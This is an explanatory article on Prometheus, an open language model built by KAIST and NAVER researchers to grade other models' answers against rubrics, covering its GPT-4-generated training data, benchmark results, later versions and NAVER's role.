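# Prometheus, an open language model that grades other models, and NAVER AI Lab's part in it

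## Why an open evaluator was built, and who at NAVER worked on it

Prometheus is a language model that grades text written by other language models. A user supplies an instruction, an answer and a written standard for judging it, and Prometheus returns a short critique and a score from 1 to 5. Researchers at KAIST, a science and technology university in South Korea, and at NAVER, the company behind the country's best-known search engine, developed it in 2023 with colleagues at the University of Washington and MIT. Kim, Shin and colleagues described the model in *Prometheus* (2023), released it with its training data and code for anyone to download, and presented the work in May 2024 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Prometheus was meant as a free substitute for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, which researchers usually paid to use when they wanted a machine to grade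 long answers.

### The trouble with grading long answers

A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test using an answer key. This doesn't work for a request such as "explain this diagnosis to a worried parent", because two good replies may hardly share a sentence. For about twenty years, researchers made do with word-overlap metrics, chiefly BLEU, developed for machine translation, and ROUGE, developed for summarization. Both count the words and phrases that a new answer shares with a reference answer, which is an exemplary answer prepared beforehand.

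A metric that counts matching words can score a false answer above a correct one. If the reference answer is "The drug lowers blood pressure in most patients," the false answer "The drug raises blood pressure in most patients" would score higher than the correct answer "Most people who take it see their blood pressure fall," because it repeats seven of the reference's eight words instead of three. Later metrics such as BERTScore use a neural network to compare meanings, but they still measure closeness to one reference, which is a poor guide to tone, clarity or tact.

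People can judge those things, but doing so is slow and expensive. For *FLASK*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023) hired ten graders with degrees in fields from chemistry to economics to score four chatbots on 200 questions. They found that the graders tended to give scores near the middle of the scale, and warned that people tire on questions that demand expert knowledge, such as programming tasks.

By 2023 many researchers were using GPT-4 to grade models' answers. They put the question, the answer and some grading instructions into a prompt and asked for a score. Early studies found that with good instructions, GPT-4's scores were close to people's, and Kim and colleagues call the practice the "de facto standard" for long answers.

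### Scores, pairs and correlation

Researchers call a language model in this role an evaluator model, or a judge. In direct assessment, the evaluator sees one answer and scores it on its own. In pairwise ranking, it sees two answers and picks the better one. The terms come from Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, who write direct assessment as a function:

f(i, r, a, e) → (v, s)

Here i is the instruction, r the response, a the reference answer and e the evaluation criterion. The evaluator produces written feedback, v, and then a score, s, which is a whole number from 1 to 5. The criterion is a score rubric that describes the quality being judged and what a response must do to earn each of the five scores. For pairwise ranking, the function takes two responses, the rubric contains only the description of the quality, and s is the name of the better response.

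A general chat model can do either job from instructions alone. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task, here graded answers, until it does that task reliably. They can then use an evaluator's scores to train another model to give answers that score higher. An evaluator used this way is called a reward model. Reward models typically learn from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, so they learn what people like in general and have little ability to apply a new criterion.

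To check an evaluator, researchers have people score the same answers and compute the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. With x for people's scores, y for the evaluator's, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages, the formula is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The result is 1 when the scores rise and fall in exact proportion, near 0 when they have no such relation, and −1 when one set falls as the other rises. Each score enters the formula only as a distance from that grader's own average, so a grader's general severity drops out. A made-up case with five answers makes the effect plain:

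| Grader | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.4 | |
| Harsh judge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| Uneven judge | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.4 | 0.81 |

The harsh judge always scores one point below people, so its correlation with them is perfect even though their scores never match. The uneven judge matches people on three answers out of five and has the same average as they do, but its correlation is only 0.81 because it puts C above D. The harsh judge would be better for choosing between two chatbots, but not for publishing only answers that score 4 or more, because it would pass only E, while people would pass both D and E. Most of the headline results for Prometheus are Pearson correlations, and a high correlation doesn't show that the evaluator gives the same scores as people.

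### FLASK, the step before

Nine KAIST researchers released FLASK in July 2023, three months before Prometheus, and four of them also worked on Prometheus. FLASK already had most of the elements used in Prometheus. Ye and colleagues divided the quality of an answer into 12 skills, among them logical correctness, factuality, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness, and wrote a rubric for each. They gathered 1,740 test items from 122 existing datasets. For each item, GPT-4 chose the three skills that mattered most and scored the answer from 1 to 5 on each. It had a reference answer and wrote out its reasons before giving the score.

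ROUGE-L, which compares two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, correlated with human scores at 0.289 on the 200 items that people had also graded. GPT-4 reached 0.673 when it gave one overall score and 0.732 with the skill rubrics. When Ye and colleagues removed the reference answer, the correlation fell to 0.566, much further than when they removed the rubrics (0.696) or the written reasons (0.683). The rubrics helped GPT-3.5, a weaker grader, less. Its Pearson correlation stayed at 0.45, though two measures based on rank order rose.

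However, the list of skills was fixed, so a user who cared about humor could not grade for it. Ye and colleagues tried criteria written for each question on the 89 hardest items, and found that with these criteria, scores changed less when they padded an answer with extra words. They did not extend the method to other items because each one needed additional annotation and a manual check. They also still relied on GPT-4 as the grader.

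### The case against relying on GPT-4

OpenAI did not disclose how GPT-4 worked, so outside researchers could not study why it gave a particular score or improve its grading. Kim and colleagues also objected that academic research would depend on a for-profit company for fair evaluation. This concern has some basis, because OpenAI's own chatbots were among the models that researchers had GPT-4 grade. Kim and colleagues add that a team developing a new model may not want to send its outputs to OpenAI.

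OpenAI also changed its models on its own schedule, so a study that depends on one version may not be repeatable with the next. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4's grades for the same answers differed more between the March and June 2023 versions than between repeated runs of the June version. Scores from the repeated runs correlated at 0.925 on Vicuna Bench and 0.952 on MT Bench, two sets of chat questions, while scores from the two versions correlated at only 0.833 and 0.857. The gap was narrower on questions from FLASK, with correlations of 0.835 between runs and 0.785 between versions. OpenAI let customers request a dated version, which reduces the problem for as long as the company keeps that version available.

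Grading with GPT-4 was also expensive. Kim and colleagues give the example of a team comparing four variants of a model, each in four sizes, on 1,000 test items. They estimated that having GPT-4 do the 16,000 gradings would cost over $2,000, or at least 12.5 cents per grading at 2023 prices. A large company would hardly notice that sum, but a university group that grades its models again after every change in training would have to pay it each time.

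Open evaluators existed by then, but they judged answers by general qualities such as helpfulness, or by a single notion of which answer people prefer. Kim and colleagues cite AlpacaFarm, a framework for testing chatbots, which prompts the evaluator to choose the response that is generally preferred. Users often have narrower criteria. The authors' examples include whether an answer is playful, culturally sensitive, readable for a child, or formal enough to send to one's boss. GPT-4 could follow a rubric of that kind, but in the authors' early trials even the largest open model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), could not follow one well enough.

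To address these problems, the researchers had GPT-4 write 100,000 graded answers under 1,000 different rubrics. They named this dataset the Feedback Collection and fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on it. This solves the problem of changing versions, because users keep a copy of the model, and it reduces the cost to that of running a computer. It only partly solves the problem of secrecy, because anyone can inspect Prometheus, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how GPT-4 arrived at the grades Prometheus learned from.

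### NAVER's part in the first Prometheus

Six of the eleven authors listed NAVER AI Lab or NAVER Cloud, the group's cloud-computing company, as an affiliation. The table compares the affiliations in the paper with the names that NAVER AI Lab marks as its own in its publication list.

| Author | Affiliations in the paper | Role in the paper | Marked as the lab's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seungone Kim | KAIST AI, NAVER AI Lab (intern) | Joint first and corresponding author | No |
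| Jamin Shin | NAVER AI Lab, NAVER Cloud | Joint first and corresponding author | Yes |
| Hwaran Lee | NAVER AI Lab, NAVER Cloud | Author | Yes |
| Sangdoo Yun | NAVER AI Lab, NAVER Cloud | Author | Yes |
| Seongjin Shin | NAVER Cloud | Author | No |
| Sungdong Kim | KAIST AI, NAVER AI Lab, NAVER Cloud | Author | No |

Yejin Cho, the third joint first author, and Minjoon Seo, the last-named author, were both corresponding authors at KAIST. Of the three joint first authors, only Jamin Shin had no affiliation outside NAVER.

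In the main text of the paper, Kim and colleagues do not say who did what, and neither the lab's list nor the project's website gives this information. The closest detail available is that each author wrote grading rubrics for the initial batch of 50. The order of names and the joint first authorship suggest that people at NAVER had a leading role, but they do not show who designed the dataset, trained the model or ran the tests.

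Three members of the Prometheus team, Sungdong Kim, Jamin Shin and Minjoon Seo, had also co-written a 2023 paper on training language models with machine-made feedback. The team compared Prometheus with the reward model from that paper. NAVER AI Lab also lists EvalLM, a tool for testing prompts against criteria that users define. Shin co-authored that work with another member of the lab and three researchers from KAIST.

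NAVER also provided money through a joint research center. Kim and colleagues thank the KAIST-NAVER Hypercreative AI Center and two South Korean government projects for their support. They give figures of 40% and 20% for the government projects and none for the center. On the project's website, *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) credit only the center. FLASK had the same three sources of support, although all its authors listed KAIST as their affiliation.

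NAVER announced the AI Lab in October 2020. The reporter Jin-gyu Lee writes in *Naver Establishes AI Research Institute* that the company separated and enlarged the research group of CLOVA, its AI division, to work on medium- and long-term questions. NAVER AI Lab describes its mission as long-term research that benefits both the AI community and NAVER's platform, and its fields range from computer vision to speech recognition. Evaluation is a small part of its work, and one of its job descriptions lists "new evaluation metrics" among its topics in language modeling.

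The joint center dates from May 2021, when NAVER signed an agreement with KAIST's graduate school of AI. Aju Daily reported that it would bring together about 100 researchers from the two institutions to build large AI models that help creative people make multimedia content. Seungjin Lee reported in *Naver Opens AI Research Center at Second Headquarters '1784'* that the center opened in April 2022 on the fourth floor of 1784, NAVER's second headquarters building. Its main topics include measuring the quality of generated content, though grading text is not closely related to the center's purpose. Minjoon Seo is one of its eleven professors.

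### Where the NAVER link ends

NAVER people also worked on the next Prometheus model, *Prometheus-Vision* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, January 2024), which evaluates answers about images. Two of the paper's five authors gave NAVER affiliations: Seungone Kim, again as an intern at NAVER AI Lab, and Geewook Kim, of KAIST and NAVER Cloud. The body of the paper names no funder. NAVER Cloud's *Up-to-date Publications* lists the paper among the company's 2024 papers, where Seungone Kim's affiliations are by then KAIST and Carnegie Mellon University.

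Prometheus 2 followed later in 2024, and NAVER is no longer among its ten authors' affiliations. Jamin Shin lists KAIST, and Seungone Kim did the work as a master's student at KAIST and an intern at LG AI Research, which belongs to a different Korean business group. The acknowledgments list a grant from LG AI Research and one from the South Korean government, at 50% each. One of the two training sets for Prometheus 2 is still the Feedback Collection. Kim and colleagues made the other by pairing up answers from it, with the same 1,000 criteria, 20,000 instructions and 20,000 reference answers.

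## How the first Prometheus was trained, how it grades, and what its authors measured

GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the data used to train Prometheus to grade. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 produce this dataset, the Feedback Collection, in stages. In the last stage, they gave it a score and asked for an answer to match. This kept the dataset balanced, but it also accounts for much of Prometheus's best test result.

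### How GPT-4 wrote the Feedback Collection

The authors began with 50 rubrics of their own. They showed GPT-4 four random rubrics at a time and asked for a new one that people in some setting or industry might find practical. GPT-4 then paraphrased the new rubrics so that Prometheus would learn to handle similar criteria worded differently. After ten rounds they had 1,000 rubrics.

For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions and a reference answer to each. Each instruction had to call for the quality in the rubric without mentioning it. A math problem, for example, would not suit a rubric about whether a text is formal enough for one's boss.

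Finally, GPT-4 received an instruction with its rubric and reference answer, plus a target score. It wrote an answer that would deserve that score, then feedback to justify it. Repeating this for every score from 1 to 5 gave 1,000 × 20 × 5 = 100,000 graded answers. The answer written for a 5 is separate from the reference answer. In early trials, GPT-4 wrote all the parts at once, and the answers meant for different scores were too similar.

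Each score appears 20,000 times in the training data. If most of the examples had earned a 5, the model could have done well in training by guessing high. The FLASK data had this problem, and only 30,000 of its 67,500 graded answers remained after Kim and colleagues evened out the scores to train a comparison model.

They also matched the answers for length, because language models used as evaluators tend to favor longer answers. They told GPT-4 how many sentences the reference answer had and asked it to write the same number. Most answers were around 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, whatever their score. In later tests, Prometheus did not give higher scores to longer answers, though the authors note that none of the test answers were padded to fool an evaluator.

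In statistical checks of the data, the authors found that the rubrics shared little wording and that the score descriptions grew steadily more positive from 1 to 5. These checks can't show whether an answer written to deserve a 2 actually does.

They made a test set, Feedback Bench, by the same procedure. One part has new instructions for the 1,000 training rubrics, and the other has new instructions for 50 new rubrics.

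### Training and the grading prompt

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models of Llama-2-Chat, the conversational version of Llama 2, on eight A100 graphics processors. They trained the model to write its feedback first, then the marker "[RESULT]", then the score. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so this order lets the feedback influence the score. The marker lets a program find the score, and the authors found that it also kept the output from breaking down. Without this training, Llama-2-Chat rarely gave its score in a form that a program could read.

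To grade an answer, the user fills in a fixed template with four inputs. This example comes from Feedback Bench:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it |
| Answer to grade | A short account with chemical formulas and words such as "chloroplasts" |
| Reference answer | An account that compares plants to little chefs gathering ingredients |
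| Rubric | Can a non-expert understand the answer? From 1 (full of jargon) to 5 (completely clear) |
| Feedback from Prometheus | Generally understandable, but leaves terms unexplained and lacks a relatable comparison |
| Score from Prometheus | 3 |

GPT-4 also gave this answer a 3, and human annotators rated the two critiques as equally good.

The authors ran Prometheus with some randomness in its choice of words because its feedback was not meaningful without it. Prometheus can therefore give the same answer a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. For the comparisons with GPT-4, the authors sampled each score three times.

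KAIST AI released the models under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source license. But according to the model card, Prometheus and the Feedback Collection are also subject to OpenAI's terms of use, since GPT-4 generated the data.

### Two answers that Prometheus and GPT-4 scored differently

In one test question, a man called Suresh stands facing a pole shortly after sunrise, and the pole's shadow falls exactly to his right. The task is to work out which way he is facing. The correct answer is south, because the sun is in the east and the shadow therefore points west. ChatGPT first had him facing west, then concluded that he was facing east. The rubric's criteria were whether the answer processed the information logically, applied relevant knowledge and reached an insightful conclusion.

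GPT-4 gave the answer a 3. Its feedback correctly stated that Suresh was facing south and credited the answer with partial understanding. Prometheus gave it a 1, which is a defensible score for an answer that contradicts itself and ends up wrong. But its feedback replaced the answer's wrong direction with another wrong one, stating that Suresh was facing west. The annotators still marked GPT-4's feedback as too abstract. Prometheus wrote more about what was wrong with the answer, and a reader who didn't work out the directions could easily think its critique was better.

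The other case is a C++ program that should count how often a given word appears in a file. The program stores the target word in a variable but reads each word of the file into that same variable, so it compares each word with itself and counts every word in the file. It also calls a function in a way that standard C++ does not allow. GPT-4 found both faults and gave the program a 3, which is high for code that doesn't work. Prometheus called it correct, efficient and well documented, and gave it a 5.

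Kim and colleagues use this case to argue for a different starting model when the task is grading code. They trained Code-Llama, a version of Llama 2 specialized in programming, on the same data, and it gave the program a 3, the same score GPT-4 gave. Yet its feedback also said that the program counted the word correctly, and it took off points for things such as sparse comments without finding the main bug.

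### What each part contributes

Kim and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out one part each time, to find out which parts mattered. The table shows Pearson correlations with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench and with the target scores on the Feedback Bench subset that has new rubrics.

| Version | Vicuna Bench | Feedback Bench, new rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.457 | 0.847 |
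| Without written feedback | 0.413 | 0.673 |
| Without the rubric | 0.355 | 0.745 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.349 | 0.626 |

Leaving out the reference answer reduced performance the most on both tests. But Vicuna Bench has only 80 questions, and the gap there between 0.349 without the reference answer and 0.355 without the rubric is too small to be meaningful, so the rubric may matter just as much on that test.

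The authors reason that an evaluator given only a question and an answer must decide what a good answer needs, work out such an answer, and then compare the given answer with it. The rubric covers the first step and the reference answer covers the second. This matters most for a small model, which may be unable to answer the question itself.

However, somebody has to write a top-scoring reference answer for every question. The same one can be used for every model being tested, so the team in the earlier example would need 1,000 of them to grade its 16,000 answers, which is still a lot of work for people. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reference answers for Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, which brings back some of the reliance on GPT-4 that Prometheus was meant to end.

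Later tests with other models support using both rubrics and reference answers, but differ on which helps more. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave nearly the same prompt to GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, neither specially trained to grade. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.638 without the reference answer and to 0.591 without the criteria. Llama 3.1's correlation fell further, from 0.641 to 0.581 and 0.555. Written reasons made almost no difference to GPT-4o when it had both aids (0.666 with reasons, 0.664 without), but they helped when it had neither.

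In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) found the opposite order of importance on 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six inexpensive judges, built on models from 2026, agreed with one another about as well when given only the official answer (0.888, where 1 is perfect) as when given the full rubric (0.880). Their agreement fell to 0.628 when they had neither. Lin measured how well the judges agreed with one another, not with people. The kind of question probably matters too, since an official answer can settle a physics exam question but not whether a reply is tactful.

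A reference answer is also of little use if the evaluator ignores it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges with reference answers that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training. Even strong judges frequently failed to follow the reference, on questions that were otherwise trivial to grade.

### The comparison with people

For the human study, Kim and colleagues drew 45 items at random from Feedback Bench, Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, leaving out math and coding questions. Each item had its own rubric. Nine annotators, paid $50 each for at least three hours' work, formed three groups, and each group compared feedback from two evaluators. The annotators saw the rubric and the reference answer, and had to score the response themselves before comparing the two critiques, which appeared in random order.

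Prometheus's scores correlated with people's at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper model. The comparison used only 45 items, so the lead over GPT-4 is weak evidence of a real difference. If each item counts once, the usual 95% confidence interval for Prometheus's correlation runs from about 0.82 to 0.94. The gap between Prometheus and GPT-3.5 is much too large to be due to chance.

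The choice of items probably helped Prometheus. The authors concede that GPT-4 was still hard to beat on math and code, and the C++ program shows how badly Prometheus could grade code. Some items also came from Feedback Bench, where GPT-4 had written the answers to range evenly from very poor to excellent. Correlations tend to be higher when answers vary widely in quality, because large differences are easier to spot. In the Prometheus 2 paper, Kim and colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.449 between the same model's scores and human scores on FLASK.

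The annotators preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.62% of the time and to GPT-3.5's 79.57% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being general or abstract, and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical. In one case, the evaluators used a rubric to grade whether an answer gave a balanced view of why people shop at small local businesses. Both evaluators gave the answer a 4, but Prometheus also criticized it for not going deeply enough into how such shopping helps the local economy. The annotators marked this as overly critical.

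Kim and colleagues suspect that training a model only to evaluate teaches it to look for faults. This could help a developer who wants to find a chatbot's weaknesses. It is more of a problem for a user with a fixed pass mark, and a high correlation does not reveal the harshness, as in the earlier example of the harsh judge.

### Agreement with GPT-4

The authors also compared Prometheus with GPT-4 on a larger set of 2,360 items and 1,222 rubrics. The table gives Pearson correlations for the main evaluators. For GPT-4 itself, the last three columns are the run-to-run correlations given earlier.

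| Evaluator | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 0.558 | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.336 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, trained on FLASK | 0.454 | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

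Training clearly worked, since Prometheus did better on all four tests than the model it started from, and better than a Llama 2 model five times its size. But the first column seems to show that Prometheus agreed with GPT-4's grades more closely than GPT-4 itself did.

The labels in Feedback Bench are the scores GPT-4 was told to write for, not scores it gave after reading the answers. If GPT-4 was asked for an answer worth a 2 but wrote one worth a 3, the label stays at 2. If it later reads that answer and correctly gives it a 3, the test counts the grade as an error. Prometheus had trained on 100,000 answers labeled this way, so it could have learned what GPT-4 writes when asked for a 2. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both points, and call it natural that a model would beat GPT-4 on data so similar to its own training set. The figure of 0.860 shows that Prometheus can apply new rubrics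 to a familiar kind of text, but not that it grades better than GPT-4.

On the other three tests, where GPT-4 scored the answers, Prometheus's correlation falls to about 0.47. The authors suggest that the type of instruction explains the drop. Instructions in the Feedback Collection are long and detailed, such as a city planner's request for new ways to deal with traffic and pollution, while those in the other tests are short, such as a request to explain quantum mechanics.

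These figures also suggest that the 45 items in the human study were unusually favorable. If two evaluators both agree closely with people, they can't disagree very much with each other. With P for Prometheus, G for GPT-4 and H for people, the lowest possible correlation between the two evaluators is:

r(P,G) ≥ r(P,H) × r(G,H) − √[(1 − r(P,H)²) × (1 − r(G,H)²)]

For 0.897 and 0.882, this is 0.58, if both figures are based on the same human scores. Prometheus and GPT-4 must then have agreed more closely on those items than they did on Vicuna Bench, MT Bench or FLASK as a whole.

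The model trained on FLASK's 12 rubrics beat Prometheus on FLASK, 0.517 to 0.467. Kim and colleagues conclude that someone with a single, fixed grading task may do best to train an evaluator on that task. On Feedback Bench, the FLASK model was hardly better than plain Llama-2-Chat, which they take as evidence for training on many rubrics. But the FLASK model also had less than a third as many training examples as Prometheus, so the number of rubrics may not explain the whole difference.

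### Choosing between two answers

Prometheus was trained only to score single answers, but the authors also tested whether its scores could predict which of two answers people prefer. They used HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs from Anthropic that covers helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. Prometheus scored each answer separately, without a reference answer, and the higher-scoring answer counted as its prediction.

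Prometheus has only five possible scores, so ties are common. When two answers tied, the authors ran it again until the scores differed. This is less arbitrary than tossing a coin. Suppose Prometheus gives answer A a 4 on 90% of runs and a 3 on the rest, and gives answer B a 4 on 80% and a 3 on the rest. A wins a given run with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and B wins with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. All other runs are ties, so A eventually wins 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%, of the time. The method favors A, which tends to score higher, but still picks B almost a third of the time. The authors acknowledge that the comparison with models built for ranking is not quite fair.

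The 13-billion-parameter Prometheus chose the answer people preferred in 79.19% of pairs, compared with 88.69% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 reached 78.73%, one pair fewer than Prometheus. Llama-2-Chat of the same size scored 73.76% without any training in grading. The better of two open reward models scored 76.02%, and three members of the Prometheus team had helped build it.

Kim and colleagues also compared Prometheus with human judgments of MT Bench answers. People could declare a tie, so Prometheus did not have to be run again to break ties. It matched people's verdicts 57.72% of the time, compared with 63.87% for GPT-4 and 34.26% for random guessing. The researchers took these results as a sign that Prometheus might work as a reward model, but they did not use it to train another model.

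## Later versions: comparing pairs, grading image tasks and working in more languages

The first Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores in the original study, but only 0.449 on FLASK. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached 0.679 on the same answers. Prometheus did no better than GPT-3.5 (0.450) and slightly worse than Auto-J (0.473), another open evaluator of its size.

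### Why the correlation with people fell

The two tests used very different material. In the original study, each of the 45 items had its own rubric, none involved math or code, and some answers were written to vary widely in quality. The FLASK test used 2,000 answers from four chatbots and only 12 general rubrics. It included some technical questions, and its human graders tended to give middling scores.

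A rough model shows how much the spread of scores matters. Suppose an evaluator's score is the human score plus a random error. If s is the standard deviation of the human scores (roughly, their typical distance from the average) and e is that of the errors, then:

r = s / √(s² + e²)

Human scores spread evenly from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation, s, of 1.41. With that spread, a correlation of 0.897 implies that Prometheus's errors have a standard deviation, e, of about 0.70, and GPT-4's correlation of 0.882 implies about 0.76. If the human scores bunch together so that s falls to 0.70, the same errors give GPT-4 a correlation of 0.68, almost exactly its FLASK result. They give Prometheus 0.71, but its FLASK result was only 0.449. The GPT-4 version changed between the studies, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that Prometheus also made larger errors on FLASK.

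### Training data for comparisons

Kim and colleagues released Prometheus 2 in May 2024. It handles both direct assessment and pairwise ranking, whereas the first model could compare answers only by scoring each one separately.

The researchers built the comparison dataset, the Preference Collection, by pairing answers from the Feedback Collection. The five answers to each of its 20,000 instructions make ten pairs, or 200,000 comparisons in all. The answer with the higher target score counts as the better one, and "A" and "B" are each the better answer half the time. The researchers then prompted GPT-4 to write new feedback on what the two answers had in common and how they differed, without opening with the verdict.

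These verdicts still depend on whether GPT-4 wrote answers of the quality requested. If it missed by one point, the verdict still holds for pairs two or more points apart, but may not hold for the four of the ten pairs that are only one point apart. Five annotators checked the feedback in 200 examples and found that it fitted the verdict in 99.5% of them and the rubric in 98.5%, but they did not check whether the better answer had won.

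### Merging two models into one

The authors trained one copy of Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, to score answers and another copy to compare them. They then merged the weights of the two. In the simplest method, linear merging, each parameter of the final model is a weighted average:

final = a × scorer + (1 − a) × comparer

If a parameter is 0.30 in the scorer and 0.50 in the comparer, and a is 0.5, the merged value is 0.40. Repeating this for every parameter gives a single model of the original size, which takes no more compute to run than either one.

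DARE-Linear, the variant the authors chose, works with the changes that training made to the original model. To remove redundant changes, it deletes some at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Suppose the parameter started at 0.20, so training changed it by 0.10 in the scorer and by 0.30 in the comparer. If the method deletes half of all changes, it doubles those it keeps. If it deletes the scorer's change to this parameter and keeps the comparer's, the merged value is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.50. For other parameters, it deletes the comparer's change, both changes or neither, and on average the result is the same as in linear merging.

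The choice of merging method made little difference. The average correlation on four scoring tests was 0.660 with DARE-Linear and 0.652 with linear merging. The paper is inconsistent about which method was used for the 7B model, giving linear merging in its list of training settings but DARE-Linear in the text.

Kim and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in several ways to find out whether merging itself helped. The table gives the average correlation with GPT-4 on three scoring tests and the average agreement with people on three comparison tests.

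| Training | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.06% |
| Scoring data only | 0.539 | 64.82% |
| Comparison data only | – | 72.61% |
| Both datasets together | 0.485 | 73.06% |
| Two scorers merged | 0.517 | 64.13% |
| Scorer and comparer merged | 0.624 | 73.50% |

Training one model on both datasets made it a worse scorer than training it on scoring data alone. Using the same data to train a scorer and a comparer separately, then merging them, produced a better scorer. Merging two scorers trained with different random seeds gave 0.517, lower than a single scorer. This counts against the explanation that merging helps because averaging any two models cancels out some of their individual errors.

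The paper gives two FLASK figures for the merged 7B model, 0.617 in the main results and 0.659 in this comparison. Using the lower figure would reduce the model's average from 0.624 to 0.610, which would still be the highest in the table. But on MT Bench the merged model scored slightly worse than the plain scorer (0.548 against 0.561), and when comparing pairs it was less than one percentage point better than the model trained on comparisons alone.

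### How close Prometheus 2 came to people

The authors also made a larger version from Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight sets of specialized sub-networks and uses two of them for each token. The first column of figures below shows each evaluator's correlation with human scores on FLASK. The other columns show how often it chose the answer people preferred, excluding ties.

| Evaluator | FLASK | HHH Alignment | MT Bench | Auto-J Eval |
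|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained as an evaluator | 0.377 | 67.42% | 63.82% | 60.94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, untrained as an evaluator | 0.420 | 77.38% | 71.42% | 73.55% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 74.66% | 70.78% | 75.07% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 85.52% | 71.96% | 79.98% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 | 94.57% | 77.65% | 82.92% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.679 | 90.95% | 79.90% | 83.12% |

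The 8x7B model closed almost half the gap between the first Prometheus and GPT-4 on FLASK, and nearly matched Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model. But on MT Bench, training improved Mixtral's choices by only half a percentage point.

Prometheus 2 still relied heavily on reference answers. Without them, the 8x7B model's correlation with human scores on FLASK fell from 0.555 to 0.411, which is lower than Mixtral scored with reference answers and no training as a grader. GPT-4's correlation fell much less, from 0.679 to 0.616.

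Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model works only in the two formats it learned. A user who wants scores out of ten, a ranking of five answers or a checklist would need a different evaluator, such as GPT-4, which could follow a well-written prompt for any of these. Kim and colleagues also have no theory of why merging works. They guess that scoring and comparing are similar enough to combine, but that each still adds something the other lacks.

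### Grading answers about images

Prometheus-Vision, the January 2024 model that NAVER researchers also worked on, extended the first model's method to images. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write three rubrics for each of 5,000 images, or 15,000 in total. Each rubric had two instructions and each instruction had five answers, which gave 150,000 graded answers. The team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images, on this data.

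In one example, the picture is a parody of the Mona Lisa with a dachshund's head, and the rubric covers whether the answer recognizes the joke and compares the picture suitably with the original. A text-only evaluator would have to rely on a description of the picture. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way, using captions from LLaVA-1.5. Prometheus-Vision agreed with GPT-4V more closely than GPT-4 with captions did on five of eight benchmarks, and more closely than the other open models did on all eight.

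There is less evidence from human raters. Nine annotators scored 45 items, 15 from each of three benchmarks. For one benchmark, LLaVA-Bench, the paper gives the correlation with human scores as 0.786 in its introduction but 0.639 in its results section. With only 15 items, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.639 runs from about 0.19 to 0.87, so neither figure is precise. The highest correlation, 0.870, was on the in-domain test.

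### A rubric for every question

BiGGen Bench uses evaluators of this kind to test other models. In *The BIGGEN BENCH*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025) graded 103 models on 765 items in 77 tasks, including planning a trip and keeping a secret. Every item has its own reference answer and rubric. For a math problem, the criterion might be whether the solution substitutes the variables repeatedly to simplify the number, rather than whether the answer is generally helpful.

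The researchers compared three kinds of rubric by how well the resulting scores correlated with human scores. Rubrics written for each item gave the highest correlations, and an open evaluator using them did better than GPT-4 Turbo using general criteria. FLASK's 12 criteria did worse than the general ones, the reverse of the FLASK study's finding. This may be another reason the first Prometheus did so much better on its 45 items than on FLASK.

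On BiGGen Bench, Prometheus 2 8x7B's scores had a correlation of 0.471 with human scores. Further training on GPT-4's feedback raised this to 0.577, about the same as Claude 3 Opus (0.578) and close to the version of GPT-4 that supplied the feedback (0.597). Combining three runs for each answer raised it to 0.607. The model remained weak on tool use and on predicting what people think, with a single-run correlation of 0.441 on each. The result shows that an open evaluator can catch up on a particular benchmark, but the gain may not carry over to others, since Prometheus 2 had also done much better on its own test set than on FLASK.

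### More languages

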